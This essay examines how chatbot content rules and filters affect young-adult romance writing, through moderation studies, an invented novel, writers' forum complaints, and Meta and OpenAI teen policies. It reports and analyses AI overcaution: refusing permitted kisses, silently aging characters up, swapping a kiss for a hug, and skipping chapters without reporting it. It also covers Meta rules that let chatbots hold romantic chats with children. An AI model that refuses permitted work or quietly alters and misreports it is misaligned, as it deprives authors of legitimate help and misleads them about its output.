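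The company might get the results in the second row by raising the threshold on its existing filter. That would allow about 1,490 more harmless requests and 25 more forbidden ones, a ratio of roughly 60 to one. The stricter setting is better if one forbidden passage is more than 60 times as bad as one needless refusal, and many people would say it is. The third row is better for everyone, but changing the threshold can't produce it. The company would need a more accurate classifier, perhaps one that receives more of the story.

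### Asking models about challenged books

The largest recent study close to this subject, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026), is about existing books. The researchers took 200 books from the American Library Association's records of challenges, including *Forever...*, and matched them by period and genre with 200 books that had no recorded challenge. They put 17 questions about each book to six models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, for a total of 40,800 queries. Some questions asked for a plot summary or the main themes, and others asked whether a parent should let a 14-year-old read the book.

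The models refused 30 times, or in 0.07% of cases. Challenged books accounted for 27 of the refusals, but even for those books the rate was only 0.13%. Warnings such as "mature content" were 8 to 15 percentage points more common in answers about challenged books, depending on the model. The gap was 14.5 points when the user claimed to be a 13-year-old student, and it almost disappeared when the user simply asked for a summary.

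The published gaps average 11.2 points by model and about 9 by question, but the two averages should be the same because every model got every question about every book. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the finding that warnings were more common, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

The study also reports that the models overstate sexual content. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others contain any, but the models' answers mentioned it in 87.5% and 44.5% of cases. By these estimates, the models overstated sexual content in both groups but seem to have understated the difference between them, which was 43 points in the answers and about 60 in the books. Yu and colleagues conclude instead that the models exaggerate the difference.

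Even that may be unfair to the models. The researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, and a reply telling a parent that a book has no sexual content would presumably count as one. They checked a tenth of the automatic labels by hand and found 94% agreement, which shows only that the labels matched their definitions.

The study's main limitation is that it tested whether models will discuss books, not whether they will draft scenes. OpenAI's rule on minors has an exception for discussion but none for fiction, so a model could talk freely about *Forever...* and still refuse to write a kiss. The researchers also used the models through their APIs, which leave out the instructions companies add in their own apps. Anthropic's sentence against "romantic or sexual content" involving minors is in those instructions. And because each question named a published book, the models could draw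 on what reviewers and librarians had written about it, which they could not do with an unfinished draft.

In 2023, school staff in Mason City, Iowa, relied on ChatGPT's second-hand knowledge of books to comply with the state's school-library law, Senate File 496. They said they could not read every book in time, so they asked ChatGPT whether each title on a list of commonly challenged books contained a description or depiction of a sex act. They removed the 19 for which it answered yes. When the magazine Popular Science later asked about the same 19 books, ChatGPT classed only four as having explicit or sexual content.

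The magazine had worded its question differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But ChatGPT also had not received the text of any of the books. It answered from what its training data contained about them. For a much-challenged novel, that data includes years of news stories in which people call the book obscene, so a "yes" may reflect the book's reputation more than its content.

### Television scripts

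Earlier audits tested fiction itself, though on software that companies have since changed. Mahomed and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular American television series. They then ran the generated scripts and 81 real ones from the same series through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged 69% of the real scripts, including half of those rated TV-PG, and 17% to 19% of the generated ones.

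Violence caused most of the flags. Romance was one of the lowest-scoring genres among the generated scripts, but that may only mean that the models had kept it tame. The real scripts scored much higher for sexual content than the generated ones, and Mahomed and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had tuned its models to avoid sexual or romantic material.

A second result hints at the same thing. When the researchers gave GPT-4 their longest, scene-by-scene synopses, the tool flagged the requests more often than the resulting scripts. GPT-4 may have partially complied by leaving out some of what it was asked to include, but this is a guess because nobody compared the scripts with the synopses.

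The difference between 69% and 18% is also less informative than it looks. In a pilot run with the final prompt, the generated scripts averaged 576 words, while a real script averages nearly 12,000. A text twenty times as long has many more passages that can set off a filter.

### Words for who someone is

An author writing about two girls also has to worry about whether filters treat text about some identity groups differently. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation systems, including OpenAI's, Google's and one that used Claude, on text about nine identity groups. They counted only flags on text that was acceptable according to human raters or film and television age ratings. The systems wrongly flagged text about most of the groups more often than other text.

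The systems flagged text for different reasons depending on the group it discussed. They tended to connect disability with self-harm and non-Christian religions with hate. They tended to flag text about sexual orientation as sexual content, whether it concerned LGBT or straight people. A filter with that fault could raise the score of a coming-out scene with no physical contact.

One of the datasets consists of short phrases that are identical except for the identity term, so the rest of the text can't explain a difference in flags. OpenAI had trained its tool on similar phrases, and the tool made almost no mistakes for most groups. But it wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.6 times the overall rate, and phrases with terms for straight people at 1.8 times.

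Results were better on longer texts, most of them film and television plots. The wrong-flag rate was about 3% for OpenAI's tool, 6% for Meta's Llama Guard and 8% for the system using Claude. Proebsting and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for LGBT stories compared with straight ones. The wrong-flag rates cover every kind of violation, and violence was again the most common theme, so they can't be treated as error rates for romance. They do suggest that the 2% in the worked example was not too pessimistic for filters of that period.

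*A survey on GPT-3* (2022) mentions an early OpenAI filter that warned about a wholly positive text because it contained the word "lesbian". Researchers still study related faults; *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for example, deals with slurs that communities have reclaimed. The product an author uses may also matter. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on hate speech and found that the choice of system largely determined how a text was classed. These findings don't prove that a current filter would treat *Heartstopper* worse than a straight romance with the same amount of kissing, but they are a good reason to check.

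### What newer tests say about refusals

Models have become less likely to refuse harmless requests in general. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics. The repeated tests also revealed unannounced changes, such as GPT-5 starting to refuse text about medication abortion in September 2025. A model's treatment of teenage romance could also change without notice between an author's drafts.

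Anthropic publishes its own over-refusal rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The rate was later 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

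*Section 8*, an online summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of benign requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the models refused love scenes at those rates, and each refusal were independent, a 60-scene novel would have about a 2% chance of at least one refusal with Mythos Preview and a 33% chance with Opus 4.6.

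But a model that rarely refuses benign requests about child safety could still often refuse to write teenagers kissing, because those benign requests could come from parents who want to recognise the signs of grooming. The company also decides which requests count as benign. If it took the instructions for Claude's apps literally, refusing to write the kiss would be correct and would not count as an error. The figure also counts refusals, so a reply that made both characters 18 without saying so would presumably not count as an error either.

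Later cards give similar results with fewer numbers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to its predecessor on child safety and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In the Claude Fable 5 card, published in June, Anthropic found very little over-refusal but saw "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". It says it largely dealt with such problems by updating the system prompt for claude.ai.

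A broad instruction in a prompt can thus make up for a weakness that training has not yet fixed. That might explain why the prompt for Claude's apps is so much stricter about romance than the usage policy. The explanation is uncertain because the prompt's long child-safety section is older than Fable 5. If the explanation is right, the restriction could be temporary, since Anthropic says it is working on the underlying problems in training.

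In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses because the company has chosen a wider safety margin. With a similar statement about teenage romance, an author could at least tell whether her work was blocked because of a policy or by mistake.

### A test that would count both errors

None of these studies measures how well a chatbot drafts non-explicit YA romance. A test of this would need both requests the rules allow and requests they forbid, because if it had only one kind, a model could get a perfect score by always refusing or never refusing.

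The allowed requests could follow the kinds of scene discussed earlier, from a crush to a couple wondering whether they are ready. Closed-door chapters would need a separate score because it is unclear whether the published rules allow them. Each brief would come in versions that differ in only one respect: whether the couple is a boy and a girl, two girls or two boys, whether they are 16 or 26, or whether the model also receives the preceding chapter. If the model writes the kiss for the adults but refuses it for the teenagers, the characters' age is probably the reason. If adding the preceding chapter changes its answer, missing context was part of the problem.

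Outside researchers should not run the forbidden half of the test on their own. Every failure would produce the banned material, and making it could be a crime in some countries. A company could run this part internally, after taking legal advice and with a child-protection organisation supervising, and publish only the counts.

Counting refusals would miss too much in the allowed half. Readers would have to compare each scene with its brief and record whether the model kept the ages, the kiss and the ending, and whether it disclosed any changes. They would also have to check whether the model had sexualised a character when the brief was innocent. Editors and child-safety specialists could score the scenes separately, without knowing which model wrote them. Frequent disagreement between them would also be worth publishing, because a filter can't be expected to find a line that experts don't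 agree on.

The test would have to be large. If a model makes no errors in 300 requests, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free requests. Researchers would need over 1,100 scenes of each kind to reliably detect that a model refuses 4% of scenes about two girls but 2% of the same scenes about a girl and a boy. This is why writers' own reports can show that wrong refusals happen but not how common they are.

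The results should report the two error rates separately, because a single accuracy score can rank a filter that blocks nothing above one that works. In the worked example, the first filter makes 2,015 mistakes in 100,000 requests, so it is 98% accurate. A filter that let everything through would be 99.5% accurate, since its only mistakes would be the 500 forbidden requests it failed to stop.

The testers should use both the API and the companies' own apps, with accounts verified as adult so that age-prediction mistakes don't cause extra refusals. They should send each request several times, because the same request can get different answers, and keep some of the briefs unpublished so that companies can't train on them. They would also have to repeat the tests after updates. Within weeks of the television audit, OpenAI had moved to a new version of its moderation tool, and the researchers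 could no longer run the one they had tested.

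## How refusals change what an author can draft

The low refusal rates that companies report don't count love scenes that a chatbot wrote but quietly altered. Few YA authors have publicly described a refusal or such a change. The nearest evidence comes from comedians, from writers who tried a chatbot that researchers had instructed to refuse their requests, and from people complaining mostly about adult romance.

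### An invented novel, from plan to line edit

The following novel and the chatbot's handling of it are made up for illustration and do not describe the behaviour of a real product.

Carys, who narrates, is 16 and runs the lights for the school play. Beth, also 16, has the lead. Carys has always assumed that she will eventually like boys, and she tells herself that she watches Beth so closely because of the lighting cues. After the last performance they walk home together and kiss. The next morning Carys panics and tells Beth it meant nothing, and Beth believes her. Then Beth's mother takes a job in another city. The family will leave in July, which gives Carys six weeks to admit that she lied. She admits it the day before the move. The book ends without settling whether the two will stay together or what Carys will call herself.

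The novelist first asks for a chapter plan. If the chatbot makes both girls 18 and sends them to college, the second half of the plot no longer works. An 18-year-old Beth could stay behind when her mother moved, so Carys would have no deadline and could put off her confession for years. Carys's fear would change too, because at 16 she has to go home every night to whatever her parents think, and much of her narration is about listening to them through the wall.

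A plan is short, so the novelist would probably notice if it moved the story to a college. If it kept the school but mentioned in passing that both girls had turned 18, she might miss the change until a later chapter had Beth signing a lease.

Next she asks for the walk home. A flat refusal is the easiest problem to notice, and it puts nothing false into the book. She loses some time and a rough version she might have found useful to disagree with. The bigger danger is that she takes the refusal as a judgement on the scene and cuts it, or has Carys mention the kiss in half a sentence a chapter later. The reader would then hear about the kiss only from a narrator who is already lying about it.

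The chatbot might instead replace the kiss with friendship. The girls hug at Beth's gate, and Carys thinks how lucky she is to have such a good friend. If the chatbot drafted only this scene, the novelist would surely notice the change, because in the next chapter Carys says that the kiss meant nothing. But a chatbot that drafts several chapters in a row could change later events to fit, for instance by having the girls fall out over a missed lighting cue. The result would be a coherent story about two friends who quarrel and make up, and a novelist skimming it for errors would find none.

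A love scene may also be weak for reasons other than safety training. Coral Hart, who used AI to produce more than 200 romance novels in a year, finds chatbots bad at the slow build-up that romance readers want, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*. The chatbots tend to jump straight to the obvious high point. Hart writes for adults, but a model with the same weakness would also struggle with ten chapters in which Carys avoids admitting that she is in love.

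An inserted lesson on consent or safety is easier to defend, since both girls should plainly want the kiss. A novelist can show that through action, by having Beth stop and wait until Carys steps forward. The chatbot might have Beth explain that either of them can change her mind at any time, and then have them agree to talk to a trusted adult. Nobody else in the book speaks like that. The speech also shifts the theme by implying that the harm comes from the kiss, when in this story it comes from Carys's lie the next morning. The novelist would notice a whole speech and could delete it, but she would be slower to see a pattern in one cautious remark every few pages.

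The hardest change to detect is a vaguer attraction. In the novelist's brief, Carys realises during a rehearsal that she wants to kiss Beth, and this frightens her. In the chatbot's draft, Carys has a feeling she can't name. Carys is supposed to know what she feels and refuse to say it. If every passage about Beth is vague, the reader can't tell that Carys is lying when she says the kiss meant nothing. The novelist may put the vagueness down to the model's style, since plenty of good novels contain a sentence like that and many questioning characters don't have a name for what they feel. She would have better grounds for suspicion if the same chatbot wrote plainly about a boy's crush on Beth.

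At the line-editing stage, the novelist has already written the text herself. She gives an editing tool her 30 chapters and asks it to fix commas, tenses and repeated words. It works through chapter 13 and stops at chapter 14, the walk home. The plot doesn't change, but the most important chapter gets the least editing. She can deal with this if the tool reports that it stopped. If it skips the chapter without telling her, she may not realise until someone finds the uncorrected typos.

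The tool could also keep working but tone down some phrases. The author could easily approve a change from "I wanted to kiss her" to "I wanted to be near her" without noticing it among several hundred corrected commas.

### What writers have reported

The closest research on how filters affect creative work is about comedy. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues held three-hour workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI, half of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and then discussed how it had gone.

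Comedians often start with weak or offensive material and then decide what to keep. Many said that the filters took over this decision, which they regarded as theirs. One complained that the models begin removing things "before you have a chance to explore". Another saw little need for the filters, since a writer who dislikes what the model produces won't use it.

Carys's author could make a similar complaint. She might want to see a version in which Carys says outright that she wants to kiss Beth, and then tone it down. If the model will write only the hazy version, she loses that choice. The comedians' argument applies only to material that the rules allow, where the remaining question is what suits the book. It doesn't justify an exception to the ban on sexual content involving minors, which covers rough drafts too.

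Some of the comedians' complaints also resemble the blurring of Carys's attraction. One said the model was "taking out the gay language" to make the material more palatable. Another reported that the model was uncomfortable writing a monologue about an Asian woman but wrote one from a white man's perspective when asked.

Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about censorship and asked the groups about moderation, so the comedians may have talked about it more than they would have unprompted. The models are also three years old. The researchers deliberately don't generalise beyond comedy, and part of what the comedians missed was offensive or sexually suggestive jokes, which a YA romance doesn't need. The comedians also found much of the output bland, so a model without filters might still have written a dull scene of the walk home. Their average score for the tools as creative support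 was 54.6 out of 100, where 50 counts as mediocre.

Complaints about blocked kisses come mainly from OpenAI's user forum. In one thread, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a poster describes a romance in which two characters kissed "deeply, hungrily". ChatGPT flagged the scene as porn, and the poster had the characters only press their foreheads together instead. The substitution is almost the same as the one in the invented novel, except that here the author made it, under pressure from the tool. Another poster couldn't get characters to kiss or even hug in fan fiction. A third reported that, after 4 October, ChatGPT would no longer summarise their saved background notes on a fictional world because it classed them as explicit.

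A novelist in another thread, *Censorship makes writing an adult novel with ChatGPT impossible*, was writing about a boy who doesn't feel he deserves a relationship and a popular girl who wants one with him. The novelist reports a policy warning every time the two kissed or held each other. The post doesn't give the characters' ages. The novelist says later scenes were going to go further, and if the characters are teenagers, ChatGPT would have been right to refuse at least some of those scenes.

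These threads make it believable that a filter sometimes stops an ordinary kiss, but they aren't evidence about YA. Most of the posters want an adult mode for explicit or mature scenes. One lists "NA/Ya" among the kinds of romance they write, but complains about "sexy" scenes in general. None of the posts includes enough of the conversation to judge whether the refusal was wrong, and people whose scenes went through had little reason to post.

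Published accounts by YA authors are rarer still, and one of the few is favourable. Melissa Knight, who writes Christian romances for teenagers, asked Microsoft's Copilot for the first chapter of one. *Thoughts on AI* (Knight, 2025) describes the result, a school scene in which a girl keeps glancing at a boy during roll call. Knight thought the teenage behaviour was authentic. Copilot didn't refuse, make the characters older or lecture her. But this was a single attempt at the mildest kind of scene, a crush, and Knight didn't ask for a kiss.

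Authors also have a reason not to complain publicly about refusals. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) reports that even a hint of AI use can damage a creative career, whether the person admits or denies it. The Week's *When bots write books* describes a debut novelist who lost an American deal worth more than $2 million over suspicions that he had used AI to write the book, which he denies. A YA author who complained that a chatbot wouldn't write her characters' first kiss would reveal to her publisher and readers that she had asked it to. The shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence that refusals aren't causing problems.

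### The case that little is lost

Most novelists would never ask a chatbot to write a scene for them. *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely*, from the University of Cambridge, reports on a survey of 258 published British novelists carried out between February and May 2025. A third used AI in their work, mostly for tasks such as finding facts, which about 20% did. About 8% used it to edit text they had written without it. When asked about AI writing whole novels, 97% felt "extremely negative", and 87% felt the same about short sections. About one in eight therefore had a milder view of using AI to write short sections, the kind of request that a chatbot might refuse.

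American figures support this. Gotham Ghostwriters' *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025) surveyed 1,481 working writers, 291 of them fiction authors. One in five fiction authors used AI every day, but fiction authors and journalists were the groups least likely to use it at all. Publishers Weekly (2025) calls the fiction authors "much more wary" than other writers. Those who didn't use AI were uniformly angry about it. *Don't train your model on my novel* finds that a sizeable minority of recent books carry a statement on the copyright page rejecting generative AI.

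BookBub, which promotes e-books, got somewhat different results when it surveyed more than 1,200 authors. About a third used AI for plotting, outlining or writing, and The Decoder reports that most of them didn't tell their readers. Nine in ten of the Cambridge novelists had traditional publishers, and BookBub's authors may include more who publish themselves. If so, refusals would matter more to self-published romance writers than to novelists with editors and contracts. All these figures could soon be out of date. Gotham Ghostwriters was running a second survey in 2026, *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026*, with results due early in 2027.

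An author who uses AI can still write the kiss herself, and she may well write it better. The walk home is the chapter most likely to draw on her memories of being 16. Knight uses AI for grammar, synonyms and research but insists that the stories in her novels will be her own, shaped by her experiences and failures. Stephen May, a historical novelist who took part in the Cambridge project, worries that AI will remove the necessary "friction" from a first draft and leave a weaker book. TextProject argues that stories for young readers still need human creativity and lived experience. On this view, when a chatbot refuses to write chapter 14, the novelist has to do work she should have been doing herself.

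An experiment by Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), reported in *Beyond Compliance*, gives this view some support. The researchers asked 22 creative writers aged 20 to 33 to bring requests for help with planning, drafting and revising their own unfinished work. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to refuse all the requests, although they were harmless. Each writer read at least 18 refusals in several tones, from apologetic to scolding. The refusals explained why a person would do the task better and suggested three things to do instead, such as visiting a café or reading a related story.

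Many of the writers found the refusals useful in some ways. One, who had been ready to edit whatever the AI produced, decided to research real experiences first to make the writing more realistic. Another dropped a plan to ask for new ideas and went back to the ones already on the page. A third said the suggested alternatives could help people write something truer to themselves. Others were less positive. One preferred not to be refused at the beginning, when ideas are least clear and a writer might "give up easier". Another said being refused when you already know what you want to write just spoils the enjoyment.

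This is good evidence that a refusal can make a writer think, but Qin and colleagues measured the writers' reactions, not their writing, so we don't know whether their stories improved. The participants also already knew that the refusals were part of a study. The reasons they were given were about craft, whereas a refusal that cites child safety implies to Carys's author that something is wrong with the kiss, not that she would learn more by writing it herself.

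The benefit also depends on the writer knowing that the chatbot has refused her request. If it silently turns the kiss into a hug, she gets a page that looks finished, without a pause for thought or a list of alternatives. The argument that friction is useful therefore supports only open refusals. A novelist who wants that friction can also get it at any time by closing the chatbot.

### Editing, translation and accessibility

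Refusals can also affect authors who have written their own scenes and want AI only to edit or translate them. One poster on OpenAI's forum uses AI only to check grammar and translate, and says the filters make even those basic tasks impossible. That is probably an exaggeration, but the complaint differs from the others in the thread because the poster isn't asking a model to invent a love scene. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, writers who accepted refusals for creative tasks mostly still wanted the AI to comply with technical ones such as correcting grammar, which they saw as ordinary software work.

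OpenAI's ban on reworking a user's text doesn't extend to a first kiss, so its rules give an editing tool no reason to refuse such a scene. If the tool refuses anyway, the novelist can use a spellchecker or hire a human copy-editor. The copy-editor would do a better job than the tool or the spellchecker, but many novelists may be unable to afford one, since the median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, according to figures that the University of Cambridge cites.

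Translation makes a distortion much harder to catch. Suppose that in the last chapter Carys calls Beth her girlfriend, and the novelist uses a tool to translate the book into German. *Meine Freundin* usually means "my girlfriend", while *eine Freundin von mir* means "a friend of mine". If the tool chose the second phrase, Beth would become just a friend and the ending would be lost. A novelist who doesn't read German couldn't see the change, and German readers would have no reason to suspect that the original was different.

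Some writers rely on AI to get words onto the page. One fiction author told Gotham Ghostwriters that they photograph handwritten notebook pages and have ChatGPT turn them into editable text. Another has ideas faster than they can type or organise them, and uses AI to sort through what they call a "scattered brain". Neither mentions a disability, but people with hand pain, poor sight or dyslexia might use the same tools for similar reasons. Fandom Pulse's *Many Substack Publishers Are Using AI in Their Publications* says that AI has helped many disabled people who publish newsletters on Substack. It gives no number, however, and is summarising someone else's report.

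A writer who can't type for long may be unable to write chapter 14 herself if her tool won't transcribe it. She may have to wait for someone to help, and she may not want that person to read an early draft about first love. This is the strongest objection to the claim that little is lost, even if it applies to few people. How often this happens is unknown because none of these surveys asked authors whether a chatbot had refused to transcribe, edit or translate their work.

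### From one author to the genre

A changed chapter can hurt one book without affecting YA fiction as a whole. The genre would change only if many authors used models that distort love scenes in the same direction and published the results uncorrected. The novelist who rewrites the hug as a kiss has lost an afternoon, but her readers are unaffected.

AI text is common in some parts of the book market, especially romance. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes a study that used a detection tool to estimate how much of each of 14,419 self-published genre books, sold on Amazon between 2023 and mid-2026, was written by a model. The study estimated that a model wrote more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books, though these made up only 12% of unit sales. The Week cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that looked for any AI-generated text in books on sale at Amazon. It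 found some in roughly half of the books from 2025, compared with 23% two years earlier. The 2025 figure probably includes books with only a little AI text.

Neither account gives separate figures for YA, and neither study set out to measure what refusals had removed or changed. Counting AI text can't show this, because a detector can't distinguish a chapter in which the model quietly replaced a kiss with a hug from one in which the author asked for the hug. Even if AI-assisted teenage romances had older characters and fewer kisses than others, the reason might be that authors who choose to use AI prefer to write that sort of book.

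The genre could shift even if no author gave in to refusals. The study that Krass describes found that books with a lot of AI text were taking sales and top rankings from other books through sheer volume. If chatbots readily wrote chaste friendships but refused to write first kisses, people who publish several books a month would have a reason to choose friendships, and teenagers browsing cheap e-books would see more of them. This is speculation, and several facts count against it. Books with little or no AI text still account for most of the sales in that sample, traditional publishers are pulling novels they suspect were machine-written, and Copilot wrote Knight's schoolgirl crush without refusing.

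## Teenage users and romantic role-play

The user writing the novel about Carys and Beth could be 15. Teenagers write novels, and S. E. Hinton wrote most of *The Outsiders* at 16. Some write about first love while they are going through it. With a writer that young, it matters more whether the chatbot narrates the romance or takes part in it.

### Narrating a romance and playing a part in one

When a chatbot narrates a 15-year-old author's story, she reads about Carys kissing Beth on the walk home and can revise or delete the scene. In role-play, the chatbot speaks as Beth and the author answers as Carys. The words might be nearly the same, but the chatbot is now saying affectionate things to the author herself, who can reply and get more of them within seconds, at any hour. It will usually go along with whatever she seems to want, whereas a real Beth could say no, lose interest or move away.

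If an adult role-plays a romance with a chatbot playing a 16-year-old, the adult is courting a child character, even if the dialogue stays mild. That is uncomfortably close to the child-like companion chatbots that worry the Internet Watch Foundation. A novelist might have an innocent reason, such as improvising a conversation between her characters. If a company forbids this, she loses a way of working, but the chatbot can still write the conversation as a scene between two girls, which is what she needs for the book.

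It is sometimes hard to tell whether a teenager is writing fiction or role-playing. Many YA novels have a first-person narrator, and a teenager may give that narrator her own life under another name. A story can also turn into role-play gradually, if the user stops asking for scenes and starts typing only one girl's lines. The practical test is whether the user has become one of the characters.

### Meta's two sets of standards

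In August 2025 Reuters revealed *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for its chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, says Meta allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. At least one limit on how a chatbot could describe a child applied only to children under 13.

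Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. So many departments had approved the document that a simple mistake seems unlikely. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the American senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the rule "inexplicable" and complained that Meta revised it only when Reuters exposed it (Markey, 2025). He wanted Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.

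Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as talk of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. A spokesperson called these steps "interim changes" (The Decoder, 2025).

In September 2025 Business Insider obtained stricter guidelines that Meta had written for the contractors who train its chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines bar romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. The ban covers a teenager who wants a chatbot girlfriend and an adult who wants the chatbot to speak as 16-year-old Beth in a romance.

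The passages that Reuters reported from the first document concern conversations with children, whereas the second document deals with stories. According to TechBriefly, a minor may ask for a romance that is "non-sexual and non-sensual" if it is presented as literature and "the AI and the user are not characters in the narrative". Meta's example is a story in the style of *Romeo and Juliet*. No other company discussed here has distinguished narration from role-play so clearly, although Meta did so in a document it had not meant to make public.

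The same guidelines forbid giving minors advice about romantic physical contact, even holding hands. A 15-year-old could therefore get a story in which Carys takes Beth's hand but no help deciding whether to take someone's hand herself. This rule seems too strict, since a nervous teenager might not want to ask a parent about that.

Fox News describes a broader ban on any role-play that portrays a character under 18. Taken literally, this would rule out a fantasy adventure with a 16-year-old hero and no romance. Stone told Business Insider that the policy prohibits sexualised or romantic role-play involving minors, which fits the other accounts better. These accounts all date from 2025, and Meta may have changed the guidelines since.

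### OpenAI's principles for users under 18

OpenAI's Under-18 Principles of December 2025 commit the company to putting safety first, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers as teenagers, and setting clear expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. According to a copy of that month's *Model Spec* on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, OpenAI's system can instruct the model to follow the principles in a particular conversation.

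In its announcement, OpenAI says its safeguards guide the model to take extra care with "romantic or sexualized roleplay", and with self-harm, explicit content, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. "Extra care" could mean anything from a gentler tone to a refusal. O'Leary (2026), who heads global policy at the company, is more definite in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, writing that the principles "prohibit romantic engagement".

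CDO Magazine reports that models should avoid immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even when a user presents the request as fictional or educational. CW Pakistan reports that the chatbot also may not describe physical closeness to a teenager "even when the interaction is framed as part of a fictional story".

CW Pakistan describes a chatbot that acts as a teenager's girlfriend or boyfriend, so the closeness in question is most naturally read as closeness between the chatbot and the user. On that reading, calling such role-play fiction doesn't make it acceptable, but nothing forbids a story about two other people. If the restriction covered any story, a 15-year-old could not get help writing a walk-home scene.

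OpenAI's other publications support this narrower reading. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces six policies that developers can use to filter content for teenagers. One covers "romantic or violent roleplay" and another covers graphic sexual content, but none covers romance as a subject. The company also warns that vague policies can lead to "overly broad filtering". In a 2025 post for OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers and would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them "even in a creative writing setting". He did not say that the ban on flirting also applied to romance in creative writing.

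A 15-year-old should therefore be able to get help with a third-person love story that includes a crush or a first kiss, though OpenAI's announcements don't say so outright. First-person stories like Carys's are less certain. "First-person intimacy" presumably refers to a chatbot speaking as the user's partner, but a poorly trained filter might also block a narrator's "I kissed her." Closed-door scenes are even less certain, because a model that must put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals has a reason to refuse unclear requests.

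What teenagers get may also differ from the rules. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI now gives to users under 18, an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that it failed in five key areas after extensive testing. Common Sense Media is not simply hostile to OpenAI, having advised the company on the developer policies earlier that year. Its verdict is about safety, and a chatbot that fails to protect teenagers from serious harm can still refuse to role-play a harmless kiss.

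### When the system gets an age wrong

OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide in January 2026. According to *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026), the company began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. Users whom the age-prediction system classes as under 18 get this version automatically and can't turn off its protections.

The system can mistake an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult. The default to the teenage setting is meant to reduce the number of teenagers treated as adults, even though more adults will be treated as teenagers. OpenAI's announcements don't include a rate for either error. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* mentions complaints from adults whom ChatGPT had identified as teenagers, but doesn't give a number.

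Even a low error rate could put many adults in the teenage setting, because adults probably far outnumber teenagers. Suppose a service has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and correctly identifies 95% of each group. It would place 9.5 million teenagers and 5 million adults in the teenage setting, so about a third of the people there would be adults. If catching 99% of the teenagers meant wrongly including 15% of the adults, adults would make up about 60%.

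If the narrower reading of the rules is right, an adult novelist placed there by mistake should still get help with the walk home scene. She may lose more in other chapters, because under the rule Altman described, ChatGPT would refuse to help with a scene in which one of Carys's friends talks about suicide. Many YA novels deal with suicide and self-harm, so for some authors that refusal would matter more than any limit on romance.

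An adult romance author misclassified as a teenager might not realise why the chatbot had become more cautious. She might guess from the study features OpenAI built for teenagers, such as quizzes. To leave the teenage version, she has to verify her age, which Altman said may mean showing an ID in some cases or countries. He called this a privacy compromise for adults but thought it worthwhile. An author who writes under a pen name may disagree, since it could link her face or passport to her drafts.

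### The postponed adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotica, among other things. OpenAI planned to launch it that December, but Altman then told staff to concentrate on the main product until early 2026, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In March 2026 the company postponed it again to work on things that mattered to more users. It said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. By September OpenAI still had no launch date, and its existing limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

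Adult mode would change what adults can request about adult characters, but it would not affect the ban on sexual content involving minors, which overrides any such setting. Writing the first-love novel wouldn't require adult mode anyway, because the book contains no erotica.

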